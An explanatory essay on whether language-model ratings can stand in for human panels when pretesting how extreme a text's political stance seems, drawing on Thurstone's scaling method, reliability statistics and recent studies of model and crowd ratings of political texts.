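# Using language models instead of human panels to pretest how extreme a text's stance seems

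## What a pretest of stance strength measures

In psychology and communication research, a pretest is a round of ratings collected before an experiment to check that people perceive its materials, called stimuli, as intended. When an experiment concerns a contested issue such as taxation or immigration, the stimuli are often short texts that take a side, and the experiment compares reactions to mild and strong texts. A human panel rates the texts beforehand, and researchers average the ratings to define how strong each text seems. Panels take time and money, so some researchers now ask whether a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing to predict and produce text, could supply the ratings instead. The answer depends on what the panel's ratings measure.

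A team might want to know whether people trust an AI system less when it takes a strong position on raising the minimum wage. The team has 84 AI-written answers on whether to raise it, and a panel rates each from −3 (strongly against) through 0 to +3 (strongly for). The team wants to select a graded set from these answers, meaning a series with two answers at each of the seven steps. Having two keeps any step from depending on the quirks of a single answer.

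Suppose the team skips the panel, relies on its own labels, and finds that people trust the "+1" and "+3" answers equally. This could mean either that strength doesn't affect trust or that readers didn't notice that one answer was stronger than the other. A difference in trust would be no easier to interpret. If readers don't see the "+3" answers as stronger than the "+1" answers, something else about them, such as length or tone, must have caused the difference.

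*Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) argues that researchers need to check how readers perceive a text feature only when the feature's definition refers to perception, and that they should avoid such definitions. If participants don't notice that one message is longer than another, the messages still differ in length. Argument quality, however, is often defined by how people respond. In one tradition of persuasion research, a first group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness, researchers build messages from the high-rated and low-rated ones, and a second group reports its thoughts while reading. Messages that prompt mostly favorable thoughts count as strong. This procedure identifies strong arguments but doesn't show what makes them strong, so someone who has to write one learns very little from it.

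The complaint fully applies to a pretest of stance strength. But a team studying whether people distrust answers that seem extreme has to measure perception, and counting words can't replace that. The team can partly address the complaint by recording features of the text, such as hedges and concessions, alongside the ratings. A team that only wants to know how hedging affects trust can count the hedges and do without the panel.

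### Direction, extremity and whose judgment counts

Stance direction is the side of an issue that a text takes. Perceived stance extremity is how strongly readers think it takes that side. Both differ from tone. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. In its example, someone who is "so excited" to see Trump out of the White House expresses positive sentiment but a negative stance toward Trump.

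Most stance models sort texts into categories such as for, against and neutral, and don't measure intensity, according to *Directed Social Regard* (2026). Good performance at stance detection is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a mild opponent of the minimum wage from a fierce one.

People also find it easier to judge a text's direction than its strength. For *MultiOpEd* (2021), a collection of news editorials, two experts labeled short perspectives as supporting or opposing the proposition at issue, and crowdworkers then checked 500 of the labels. The workers' majority verdict matched the experts' with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *Differential Bias* (2022), workers did much less well at judging the balance between two arguments. When a pair did lean to one side, they perceived this correctly 55% of the time in one task and 72% in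 another, and they did worse still on pairs with no imbalance. Larger imbalances were easier to see. These workers judged pairs, not the strength of single texts, but their errors show that readers can miss a difference that a researcher built in.

Readers can perceive a different stance from the one an author intended. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of human feedback on contested prompts, used answers with defined stances. An "agree" answer reinforces a position with further evidence, a "disagree" answer builds a counterargument, and a balanced answer sets out the trade-offs. Such definitions specify what a writer or model should aim for, but not how strong the resulting stance will seem.

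*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the labels that writers gave their own texts with those of outside annotators, both people and language models, and found that the outsiders' labels differed significantly from the writers'. That is a measurement failure in a study of what writers feel, but it does no harm in a pretest, because the participants in the later experiment will also be outsiders. An expert's classification can also differ from a reader's impression. An economist might class a proposed wage as radical because it is far above anything yet tried, while a reader who doesn't know the going rates finds the same proposal moderate. The economist may be right about the policy, but the pretest measures how extreme the text seems to readers.

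### The panel method

The method is almost a century old. In *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929), Thurstone and Chave wanted to find out, among other things, which kind of appeal changes people's minds on a disputed issue such as prohibition or birth control. A yes-or-no vote before and after the appeal would not show any change in how extreme people's convictions were. So they built a scale from statements of opinion, spaced evenly from one end of the issue to the other. A single point on this scale gives both the direction and the strength of an attitude.

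Thurstone and Chave collected 130 statements about the church, printed each on a slip of paper, and asked 300 people to sort the slips into eleven piles. They labeled only three piles: highest appreciation at one end, strongest depreciation at the other, and neutral in the middle. They left the other eight unlabeled because a description would have determined how wide a range of opinion each pile covered, and they wanted sorters to space the piles so that the steps between them looked equal. They therefore called the procedure the method of equal-appearing intervals. Comparing the statements two at a time would have been the purer method, but 130 statements make 8,385 pairs.

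The sorters judged the statements and set aside their own views. Thurstone and Chave expected friends and enemies of the church to sort the statements alike, although judges' own attitudes can shift their placements. Thurstone and Chave discarded the work of anyone who put 30 or more statements into one pile, reasoning that the person had been careless or had misunderstood the task.

Each statement then received two numbers. Its scale-value is the median, the point on the line with half the placements on either side. Its Q-value, which measures ambiguity, is the distance between the quartiles, or the width of the middle half of the placements. In Thurstone and Chave's example, "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm" has a scale-value of 5.3 and a Q-value of only 0.7, because nearly everyone saw it as neutral. Another statement was that the church has a good influence on the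 "lower and uneducated classes" but no value for the educated. Its scale-value was 6.7, not very far from neutral, but its Q-value was 3.6, because sorters had scattered it over eight piles. It combined a claim in the church's favor with one against it, and Thurstone and Chave dropped it.

They also checked whether they had used enough sorters. Scale-values from the first 150 people differed from those of all 300 by an average of 0.074 of a step. The 300 include the 150, which makes the agreement look a little better than it was, but a separate calculation gives a similar result. The statements they kept had an average Q-value of 1.67. Under the usual normal-curve formulas, that implies a standard error of about 0.09 of a step for a median from 300 sorters. With 20 sorters it would be about 0.35, enough to make neighboring steps hard to tell apart.

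Thurstone and Chave report that their finished scale had 45 statements, four from each of the eleven intervals and one additional extreme statement. To choose them, they also asked a different group of people to mark the statements they agreed with. The statement about harmless church-going failed this test because devout and hostile people could both agree with it. The test matters when the aim is to measure people by what they endorse. The minimum-wage team only wants to know how extreme its answers seem, so it needs the sorting but not the agreement test. It has a seven-point scale instead of piles, and it will probably use the mean and standard deviation where Thurstone and Chave used the median and Q-value. Either way, the center of the ratings gives an answer's position, and a wide spread is a reason to discard the answer.

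### Position is not extremity

If half the panel rates an answer +2 and the other half rates it −2, its mean position is 0, as if it were neutral. But every rater thought it took a side fairly strongly. To measure how extreme the raters found it, the team has to drop the signs before averaging, which gives a mean perceived extremity of 2. The two calculations give the same distance from zero only when no raters disagree about the side.

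| Ratings of one answer | Mean position | Mean perceived extremity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half say +2, half say −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone says +2 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three quarters say +3, one quarter says −1 | +2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Research on word concreteness has already had this problem. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined ratings of 40,000 English words on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), with about 25 raters per word. If half the raters say 1 and half say 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. Most words in the middle of the scale showed some degree of this disagreement, and only a handful of nouns had a mean near 3 with a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Experimenters had been using mid-scale words as their "abstract"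 stimuli, so they were often comparing concrete words with words people disagreed about. When Pollock repeated some memory experiments with cleaner word lists, the well-known advantage for concrete words was missing from the first two but appeared in the third, which added a further control.

Ratings near the midpoint should be easier to interpret for stance than for concreteness, because balanced answers about the minimum wage are ordinary, while it is hard to say what a half-concrete word would be. The church-going statement also shows that readers can agree that a text is neutral. But the team can identify truly neutral answers only if it looks at the spread of ratings as well as the mean. If a language model returns a single 0, the team can't tell whether readers would agree that the text is neutral or disagree about its stance.

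### Measuring agreement

Once a panel has rated the 84 answers, the team can ask a model the same question about each one, requesting a single number or another form of response, and compare the model's ratings with the panel's means. Several statistics measure how closely the two match, and they can lead to very different conclusions.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) is the same calculation on the ranks, so it measures only how well the model's ordering of the answers matches the panel's. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the model's scores are from the panel's. It is the square root of the average squared difference between them, so an RMSE of 1 means a typical error of about one step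 on the rating scale.

Suppose that the 84 answers fall evenly on the seven steps, and that one model gives each answer exactly half the panel's value. Both correlations are 1, and the RMSE is 1.00. A second model detects only which side an answer is on, and gives −2 to everything against, 0 to everything neutral and +2 to everything for. Its Pearson correlation with the panel is still 0.93, and its RMSE is 0.76, which is better than the first model's. Yet the second model is useless for the team's purpose because it cannot distinguish a mild answer from a strong one, while doubling the first model's scores would make them match the panel's exactly. The same-side correlation, which uses only texts that lean the same way, reveals the second model's flaw because it is undefined when all of those texts get the same score.

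The panel's consistency also needs measuring. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual raters as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. For numerical ratings, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores from the whole pool. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Reliability is how closely the panel's mean ratings would match those of a second panel drawn in the same way. To estimate it from one panel, researchers calculate split-half reliability. They split the raters at random into halves, correlate the two sets of means (*r*), and correct for the halved panel size with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Thurstone and Chave used the same correction to raise a correlation of 0.848 to 0.92, but they split the statements rather than the sorters, so their figure describes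 the reliability of scores from people who took the finished test.

A panel's mean rating can be highly reliable even when its alpha is modest. Suppose the true positions of the answers are spread evenly from −3 to +3, with a variance of 4, and single ratings scatter around them with a variance of 2. Alpha is then 0.67. Averaging ten raters' scores reduces the error variance to 0.2, so the mean has a reliability of 4/4.2, or 0.95.

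For word ratings, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, advise starting with 12 raters and adding more if reliability falls short of 0.8. They expect 10 to 20 to be enough in most cases. When raters disagree more, the numbers climb quickly: if 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula calls for 32 to reach 0.8. (Conde and colleagues print 19 for this example, which is a slip of arithmetic.)

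### The reliability ceiling

An unreliable panel limits how well any model can appear to do. The panel's mean for an answer is the answer's true position plus error from the particular people who rated it, and no model can predict that error. Reliability is the share of the variance in the panel's means that comes from true positions, and the correlation between true positions and panel means is the square root of that share. Even an error-free model therefore cannot be expected to correlate with the panel above the square root of the panel's reliability. For a reliability of 0.80, that ceiling is 0.89, as Conde and colleagues point out. If the scores being compared with the panel's also contain random error, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A second panel as reliable as the first would therefore be expected to correlate with it at only 0.80, because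 both panels' means contain random error. A model that reaches 0.85 has done better than a second panel would.

The ceiling also depends on which texts are included in the calculation. The ten raters described earlier have a reliability of 0.95 over all 84 answers, which gives a ceiling of 0.98. If only the answers at +1, +2 and +3 are included, the variance of the true positions falls from 4 to 0.67 while the error variance stays at 0.2, so reliability drops to 0.77 and the ceiling to 0.88. A same-side correlation of 0.80 is therefore not far from the best that any rater could be expected to achieve against this panel, although it would look poor compared with 0.98.

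## The case that models can replace the panel

The argument for replacing the panel depends only on whether a model can predict how readers in general would see a text. A panel's mean is itself only an estimate of this, so if a model's ratings estimate it just as well, a team loses nothing by using them, whether or not the model reads like a person.

A model can rate hundreds of drafts for the price of one participant, so the minimum-wage team could start from 800 answers instead of 84, rewrite one that came out too strong, and get a new rating within seconds. The model can also repeat the ratings months later with nearly the same results. A single person has quirks that only averaging over many people removes, while a model trained on many people's writing may start out close to the average. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of political bias detection in news, cites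 earlier findings that GPT-4's ratings correlated more highly with the average human rating than the median annotator's did, and that GPT-4 labeled political stance more consistently than people did.

### A test on tweets from Congress

Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, ran the closest large test with lay raters. They took 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, half from each party. In November 2023 they recruited 597 US residents through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and each person rated 30 tweets. Participants saw only the text, without the author's name or a definition of "left" and "right". They placed each tweet on a slider from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or ticked "Not Applicable" if it had no political content. About 20 people saw each tweet, and 899 of the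 tweets received at least one position and therefore had a crowd mean.

Le Mens and Gallego gave the models the same question and scale, one tweet at a time, and let them return "NA" for a tweet without political content. They asked for a score without an explanation and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, can't have memorized the crowd's ratings, because its training data end in October 2023, a month before the crowd gave them.

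GPT-4o's scores correlated with the crowd's means at 0.92 overall, 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. The correlations were lower for a text classifier that Le Mens and Gallego had trained on about a million congressional tweets, at 0.78, 0.44 and 0.56 respectively.

The crowd's means had a reliability of 0.92 overall, 0.80 among Democrats' tweets and 0.87 among Republicans'. A second crowd's means should correlate with the first's at about those levels, so GPT-4o did as well as a new crowd would overall but worse within each party. Positions vary less within a party, which lowers correlations, but that would lower a second crowd's correlations too. The comparison isn't exact, because the reliabilities cover all 899 tweets and GPT-4o scored only some of them. Party is also an imperfect measure of which side of center a tweet falls on, because readers can place a Democrat's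 tweet to the right.

Models are much cheaper than a human panel. Le Mens and Gallego paid £1,626 for human ratings of 900 tweets, or about 9 pence per rating. Scoring the same tweets with GPT-4, the most expensive model they used, cost $1.50, less than a fifth of a cent per tweet.

### How many raters a model is worth

To compare the model with individual people, Le Mens and Gallego calculated its equivalent number of observations, a measure from research on predicting how people play games. It is the number of human ratings one has to average to predict another person's rating as well as the model does.

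Le Mens and Gallego picked one person's rating of each tweet at random and set it aside as the target. Across the tweets, GPT-4o's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with these targets. Using one other person's rating of each tweet instead gives 0.55, averaging two other people's ratings gives 0.63, and averaging three gives 0.66. They continued this up to fourteen people, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions of the random draw. Because each tweet needed one target and up to fourteen predictors, they used only tweets with at least 15 position ratings, and GPT-4o had scored 524 of those.

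| Predictor of one person's rating | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average of four others | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Average of fourteen others | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o's equivalent number of observations | 7 | 6 | 4 |

GPT-4o therefore predicted a stranger's rating much better than a single human rater did, both overall and within each party. This is the best evidence that a model beats a single human at this task.

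A pretest, however, never relies on a single human. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel as large as the one GPT-4o matches. If two people's ratings correlate at *r*, the mean rating of *n* people has a reliability of *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.55, seven raters give a reliability of 0.90, which is more than enough. For Democrats' tweets, six raters at 0.20 give 0.60, and for Republicans' tweets, four raters at 0.22 give 0.53. To reach the 0.80 that Conde and colleagues recommend for word ratings, a panel would need 16 people for the Democrats' tweets and 15 for the Republicans'. Using GPT-4o to order texts within a party is thus like using a panel a quarter to two-fifths of the size needed.

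The model's error is also harder to reduce. A team with six raters can recruit ten more, which shrinks the random part of the panel's error. If the team asks GPT-4o again at temperature zero, it gets more or less the same score with the same error.

The equivalent number is also rather sensitive to small changes in correlation. The human curve is nearly flat after the first few raters, so a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.70 would have raised GPT-4o's overall figure from 7 to at least 11. And because the equivalent number is based on correlations, it can't be used to detect a model that compresses the scale.

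### Tweets without a score

GPT-4o scored only 557 of the 899 tweets and returned "NA" for the other 342 (38%), treating them as not political. GPT-4 Turbo, which had the highest overall correlation (0.94), scored just 469. These correlations cover only the tweets each model scored, and a high correlation is easier to reach if a model skips the difficult ones.

Le Mens and Gallego checked whether GPT-4o's omissions were reasonable by counting how many people had given each tweet a position instead of ticking "Not Applicable". Tweets that GPT-4o scored averaged 18.7 position ratings, and tweets that it skipped averaged 11.6, so it tended to skip the tweets that more people had marked "Not Applicable". But about 20 people saw each tweet, which means that most readers still saw a position in the typical tweet that GPT-4o skipped.

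In a pretest, the team should lose a smaller share of texts to missing scores than Le Mens and Gallego did, because all 84 answers concern the minimum wage. The missing scores would probably fall on the mildest answers, such as one that reviews the evidence and leans only slightly toward a raise, and the team needs answers like that for its −1, 0 and +1 steps. Recording "NA" as 0 would make matters worse by counting a mild stance as no stance.

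Asking a different question can avoid the problem. Le Mens and Gallego also asked the models how typical each tweet was of the Democratic Party and of the Republican Party, and subtracted one answer from the other. With these questions, the models scored every tweet, and correlations with the crowd's means were similar overall and somewhat higher within parties. The minimum-wage team could likewise drop the "NA" option, or ask how well each answer would suit a supporter and an opponent of a raise.

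### What newer models change

These models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) reran two of Le Mens and Gallego's other tests with current models. In both tests, a model scores each sentence of a document, and the average is the document's position. Scores from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, correlated with expert ratings of 18 British party manifestos at 0.977 on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. For 36 European Parliament speeches about coal subsidies, its scores correlated with crowd ratings at 0.947. GPT-4o had already reached 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93 on the same three measures, so there was little room for improvement. The price of scoring a thousand sentences has fallen to between one and two cents.

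An average over many sentences hides most of the errors in the individual scores. Each manifesto has about a thousand sentences and each speech about twelve, but a pretest has to score each short answer correctly on its own. Denney and DiGiuseppe didn't rerun the test on congressional tweets, so its within-party figures still come from 2024 models.

They did repeat an older test on single texts, 945 tweets about two Supreme Court decisions. Three experts had labeled each tweet's sentiment toward the decision as positive, neutral or negative, which in this case comes close to stance. The models chose among the same labels, and a continuous score was calculated from the probabilities they gave to "positive" and "negative". This score correlated with the experts' mean at 0.816 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.841 for Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download. Both are modest improvements on GPT-4's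 0.789 in the original study. Because there were only three labels, the experts' mean measures how much they agreed on a tweet's direction more than how strong its stance was.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides broader support. It repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, all using the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Models and people disagreed mostly over texts that also divided people, so part of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the codebook. This helps the case for replacement, because disagreement among models could warn the team about answers that readers would disagree about.

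The same study found that crowd workers agreed with the students much less than recent models did. That is an advantage for the models when the aim is to apply a codebook correctly. But a pretest has no codebook and is meant to measure lay readers' impressions, so a model that resembles a trained coder more than a crowd worker may be the wrong substitute for the panel.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) includes a check that looks much more like the minimum-wage pretest. Three volunteers from the research group's lab rated 100 AI-written answers from −3 (extreme left-leaning) to +3 (extreme right-leaning), and three models scored the same answers. The volunteers' mean ratings and the models' mean scores correlated at only 0.626. The study deliberately drew the answers from the condition where the models agreed with each other least, so this was a hard test.

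Whether a correlation of 0.626 is poor depends on how well the volunteers agreed. If any two of them correlated at 0.55, like Le Mens and Gallego's raters over all tweets, the mean of the three would have a reliability of 0.79. An error-free model could then be expected to correlate with that mean at 0.89, and the three models fell far short. If the volunteers correlated at only 0.20, like raters of the Democrats' tweets, the reliability would be 0.43 and an error-free model could be expected to reach only 0.65, which the three models nearly did. Three raters are too few to show whether the models failed. Le Mens and Gallego advised against using their method on new material without first checking it against human ratings, and this result supports their caution.

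### Party positions and country specialists

Some of the strongest results for models come from work on whole parties. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025, forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*) analyzed 235 party manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a short English summary of what a manifesto said about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries twice, once without examples and once with three examples, on a 1-to-7 scale that described each point in words. The study averaged the resulting 18 scores.

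Benoit and colleagues compared these averages with the mean placements that country specialists had given the same parties in surveys. On most of the six issues, the correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.92. As an upper bound, they used the correlation between random halves of the specialists in one survey, which was usually about 0.90 across 1,000 splits. But this measures agreement between two half-sized panels. With the Spearman-Brown correction, two full panels would correlate at about 0.95, so the models had more room for improvement than the bound suggests.

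Their evidence on repeatability is harder to fault. After three months they reran everything on the latest versions of the same models, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.92 or more on five issues. The averaged scores of three downloadable models correlated with those of the original three at about 0.95. A team can save a copy of a downloadable model and keep using the same rater for years, which isn't possible with a human panel.

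The correlations with specialists are indirect evidence about pretests. The specialists placed parties from general knowledge, without being asked to read the manifestos. They were judging policy, and a party with a radical program may describe it in mild language. Parties also range from far left to far right, so a model can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing socialists from conservatives.

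The models' scores agreed much less with the specialists' on decentralization, meaning the transfer of power to regional and local government. Nearly all the manifestos favored it to some degree, while the specialists spread the parties over the whole scale. Different models still agreed fairly well with each other. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the specialists knew things about the parties that the manifestos left out, and a separate hand count of sentences for and against decentralization supports this conclusion. But the models' scores were also less repeatable on this issue, with the correlation between the first run and the rerun dropping to 0.69. This suggests that small differences among texts on the same side were hard for the models to score consistently.

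In a summary for the journal's website, Benoit and colleagues claim in a heading that models can locate policy positions "better than experts". A correlation with experts can't show that, because every departure from the experts counts as an error. A test on 23 coalition agreements supports the claim better. A coalition's policy should fall somewhere between its member parties' positions, and the models' estimates fell in that range more often than estimates from hand-coded sentences, except on decentralization.

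### Agreement among models

AI companies already use models in place of human graders for political judgments. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were even-handed, meaning similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Sonnet 4.5's grades for individual pairs agreed with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time and with those of Claude Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

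Raw agreement percentages can mislead when most cases get the same verdict. Five of the six models had even-handedness scores of 89% or more. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time, so 92% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.56. The correction may well lower the human graders' figure more, because at that pass rate their 85% agreement would be barely above chance. But they took part in a different evaluation and may have passed a smaller share of pairs.

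Even-handedness differs from stance strength. Two equally fierce essays on opposite sides of the minimum wage make an even-handed pair, and so do two equally timid ones. But the graders sometimes gave different weight to the kind of difference that a stance pretest has to detect. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer had noticeably deeper or more persuasive arguments than the other, while Claude failed the same pairs.

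OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored responses to about 500 prompts for bias on a scale from 0 to 1. It used five criteria, including whether a response amplifies the user's political slant and whether it presents political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI checked the grader against reference responses it had written to illustrate objectivity, but reports no figure for agreement with human graders. The results are evidence that model grading is practical on a large scale, but not that readers would assign the same scores.

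Agreement between models doesn't show that they are accurate either. They learn from overlapping text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they can make the same mistakes. Denney and DiGiuseppe acknowledge this in a test on survey answers. Two new models' scales correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.94, but they also compared the models with human judges. If several models treat a calm, academic tone as a sign of moderation and readers don't, the models will all underrate calmly written demands for a $30 minimum wage. Their scores will agree with one another but not with readers' judgments.

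Suppose the true positions of the answers have a variance of 4, as in the earlier example. Each model's ratings add an error shared by all the models, with a variance of 1, and an error of its own, with a variance of 0.2. Any two models' ratings then correlate at 5/5.2, or 0.96, but each model's ratings correlate with the true positions at only 0.88. Averaging more models raises that to 0.89 at most, because averaging cancels only the errors the models don't share.

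## The case that perception must be measured in people

The argument for keeping the human panel starts from the fact that only readers can expose an error all the models share. If every model underrates how extreme calmly written demands for a $30 minimum wage seem to people, further study of the texts will not reveal the mistake.

### Prediction and observation

An answer's perceived extremity depends on its readers. It sits at +2 if they see it as a +2. A language model isn't one of those readers, so even an accurate rating from it is a prediction of their reaction rather than a measurement of it.

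The argument that perception must be observed in people would hold even for a perfect model, because someone would still have to ask readers to find out that it was perfect. The claim that today's models predict badly is a separate, empirical one, and a better model could make it false next year.

The conceptual point establishes who is right when a model and a readership disagree, but not how often they disagree or by how much. A team needs to know both when deciding whether to pay for a panel. If a model's ratings never differed from readers' by more than a tenth of a step, the team would have little reason to insist on asking readers.

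A model's scores can become outdated when perceptions change. Suppose several states adopt a $20 minimum wage. People might have rated an answer recommending $20 as +3 before the change and +1 afterwards. A new panel would pick up the shift at once, but a model trained before it could keep giving +3. A saved copy of a downloadable model, which is attractive because its scores are repeatable, would repeat that outdated score for years.

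Language models can also predict the direction of a reaction correctly but get its size wrong. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), language models edited news to make it more acceptable to readers across party lines. The edits made readers more receptive, but less than the models predicted. Such an error is serious for a graded set of texts, because texts on the same side differ only in how extreme they are. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, likewise report that people's perceptions of bias differ from automatic evaluations.

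### Ten thousand judges of slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have made the most ambitious attempt to measure perceptions of AI answers directly. They put 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers to 10,007 US respondents, who made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each. Respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. The researchers asked whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction, and averaged the responses to score each model.

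One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model favored abolition, arguing that the penalty gives people no second chance, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, and respondents saw its answer as neutral.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven, though Republicans saw more of it. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Respondents' average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so the counts by company probably include some very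 slight slants.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports results from a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant in every major model than Democrats or Independents did. Democrats saw left-wing slant in three of the five models shown, so the two parties largely agreed about its direction but disagreed about its amount. That disagreement complicates a pretest, because the minimum-wage team wants to measure the amount.

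The researchers also tested an instruction that told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and respondents perceived less slant in them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was particularly strong among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The test was structured like a pretest, since the researchers changed an instruction to change the stance and then asked readers whether it had changed.

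Slant isn't quite the same as stance strength, however. An average slant is a position on a left-right line, so it can be small even when some readers see a strong slant. A fierce answer on an issue that doesn't divide the parties might also seem to have no partisan slant.

### Why ask users?

Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer to treat as the unbiased one. People can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. Researchers can therefore only compare answers with one another. He wants users to do the comparing because their perceptions determine whether they will trust an AI system on politics. The original study adds that slant may vary with the reader, prompt, timing and context, although existing audits often treat it as an objective property of a model.

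Hall concedes that this approach has a drawback, since users may see a false statement as neutral and a true one as slanted. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea". The drawback matters for a company deciding how its product should talk about politics. A team pretesting stimuli can accept it, because the team wants to know how strong an answer seems, whether or not the answer is right.

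He argues against letting models do the grading in his response to the bias evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI, which he calls serious and thoughtful. He grants that automated grading is easy to repeat on a large scale, but he doubts that a model can detect a bias that comes from its own training, just as partisans rarely believe they are biased. He reports that models' grades often differ from how Americans perceive the same content. He also thinks the public won't trust a company's model to rate the company's own products, which he compares to letting students grade their own exams.

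The worry about public trust hardly applies to a research team, which has no product to defend. The worry about undetected bias does apply if one model both writes and rates the answers. If training has shifted what the model treats as neutral, it could write a supposedly neutral answer on the minimum wage that readers would rate +1, then rate that answer 0. The rating would match the intended label, but both would be wrong. Using another company's model to rate the answer might reveal the mistake, unless training has shifted that model in the same way.

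Hall and his colleagues list among their key findings that models do a poor job of judging whether people would see another model's answer as biased, which bears on every pretest. Neither Hall's essay nor Harrison's article includes the size of the errors, so it is hard to tell whether the models would fail the minimum-wage team. The finding dates from 2025, and Hall treats it as temporary. He told Harrison that an AI can't accurately predict users' perceptions "right now", but suggested that companies could periodically survey small groups of users and train models on the responses, since surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly. Better prediction would remove his empirical objection to model grading, but not his point about public trust.

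In a 2026 test of chatbots, the Washington Post followed the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers' earlier method but had journalists assess the answers instead, according to Világgazdaság's Hungarian account, *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). The Post requested 30-word answers, and the journalists recorded whether each contained left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were exclusively left-leaning, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. These percentages describe what the answers contain, and ordinary readers may still find a 30-word answer mild when it gives only one side's arguments.

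### The judges' own opinions

If Republicans and Democrats see different amounts of slant in the same answer, a panel's result depends on who is on it. Psychologists argued over this problem for decades. Thurstone and Chave expected supporters and opponents of the church to sort statements the same way, and Hinckley tested that expectation thoroughly in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932).

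Hinckley chose an issue people felt strongly about, the social position of Black Americans. He spent a year collecting 230 statements, ranging from crude racism to demands for full social equality, and narrowing them to 114 clear ones. He recruited 850 students, 600 white and 250 Black, from nine schools and had them sort the statements into eleven piles by Thurstone's method. Before sorting, students marked which of six short statements came closest to their own view. Hinckley used these marks to separate white students who were prejudiced against Black people from those who favored them, and left out white students who were neutral.

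Hinckley calculated each statement's scale value separately for each group. The values correlated at 0.980 between the two white groups, and at 0.935 between the prejudiced white students and the Black students. When he picked 32 statements for a finished scale, the two white groups put them in the same order with one exception. He concluded that a carefully built scale doesn't depend on its judges' attitudes.

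If bitter opponents sort statements alike, it hardly matters whether a rater belongs to the readership. That would help the case for models, since any rater who understands the statements might be suitable.

But a correlation can't detect a constant shift between groups, and Hinckley found one. The prejudiced white students placed statements an average of 0.27 of a pile further toward the favorable end than the sympathetic white students did. He dismissed the difference as insignificant. However, the differences across the 114 statements had a standard deviation of 0.55, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.05 if the statements are treated as independent. The shift is more than five times that, so random variation among the statements is a poor explanation. It was still small, equivalent to about a sixth of a step on the minimum-wage team's seven-point scale.

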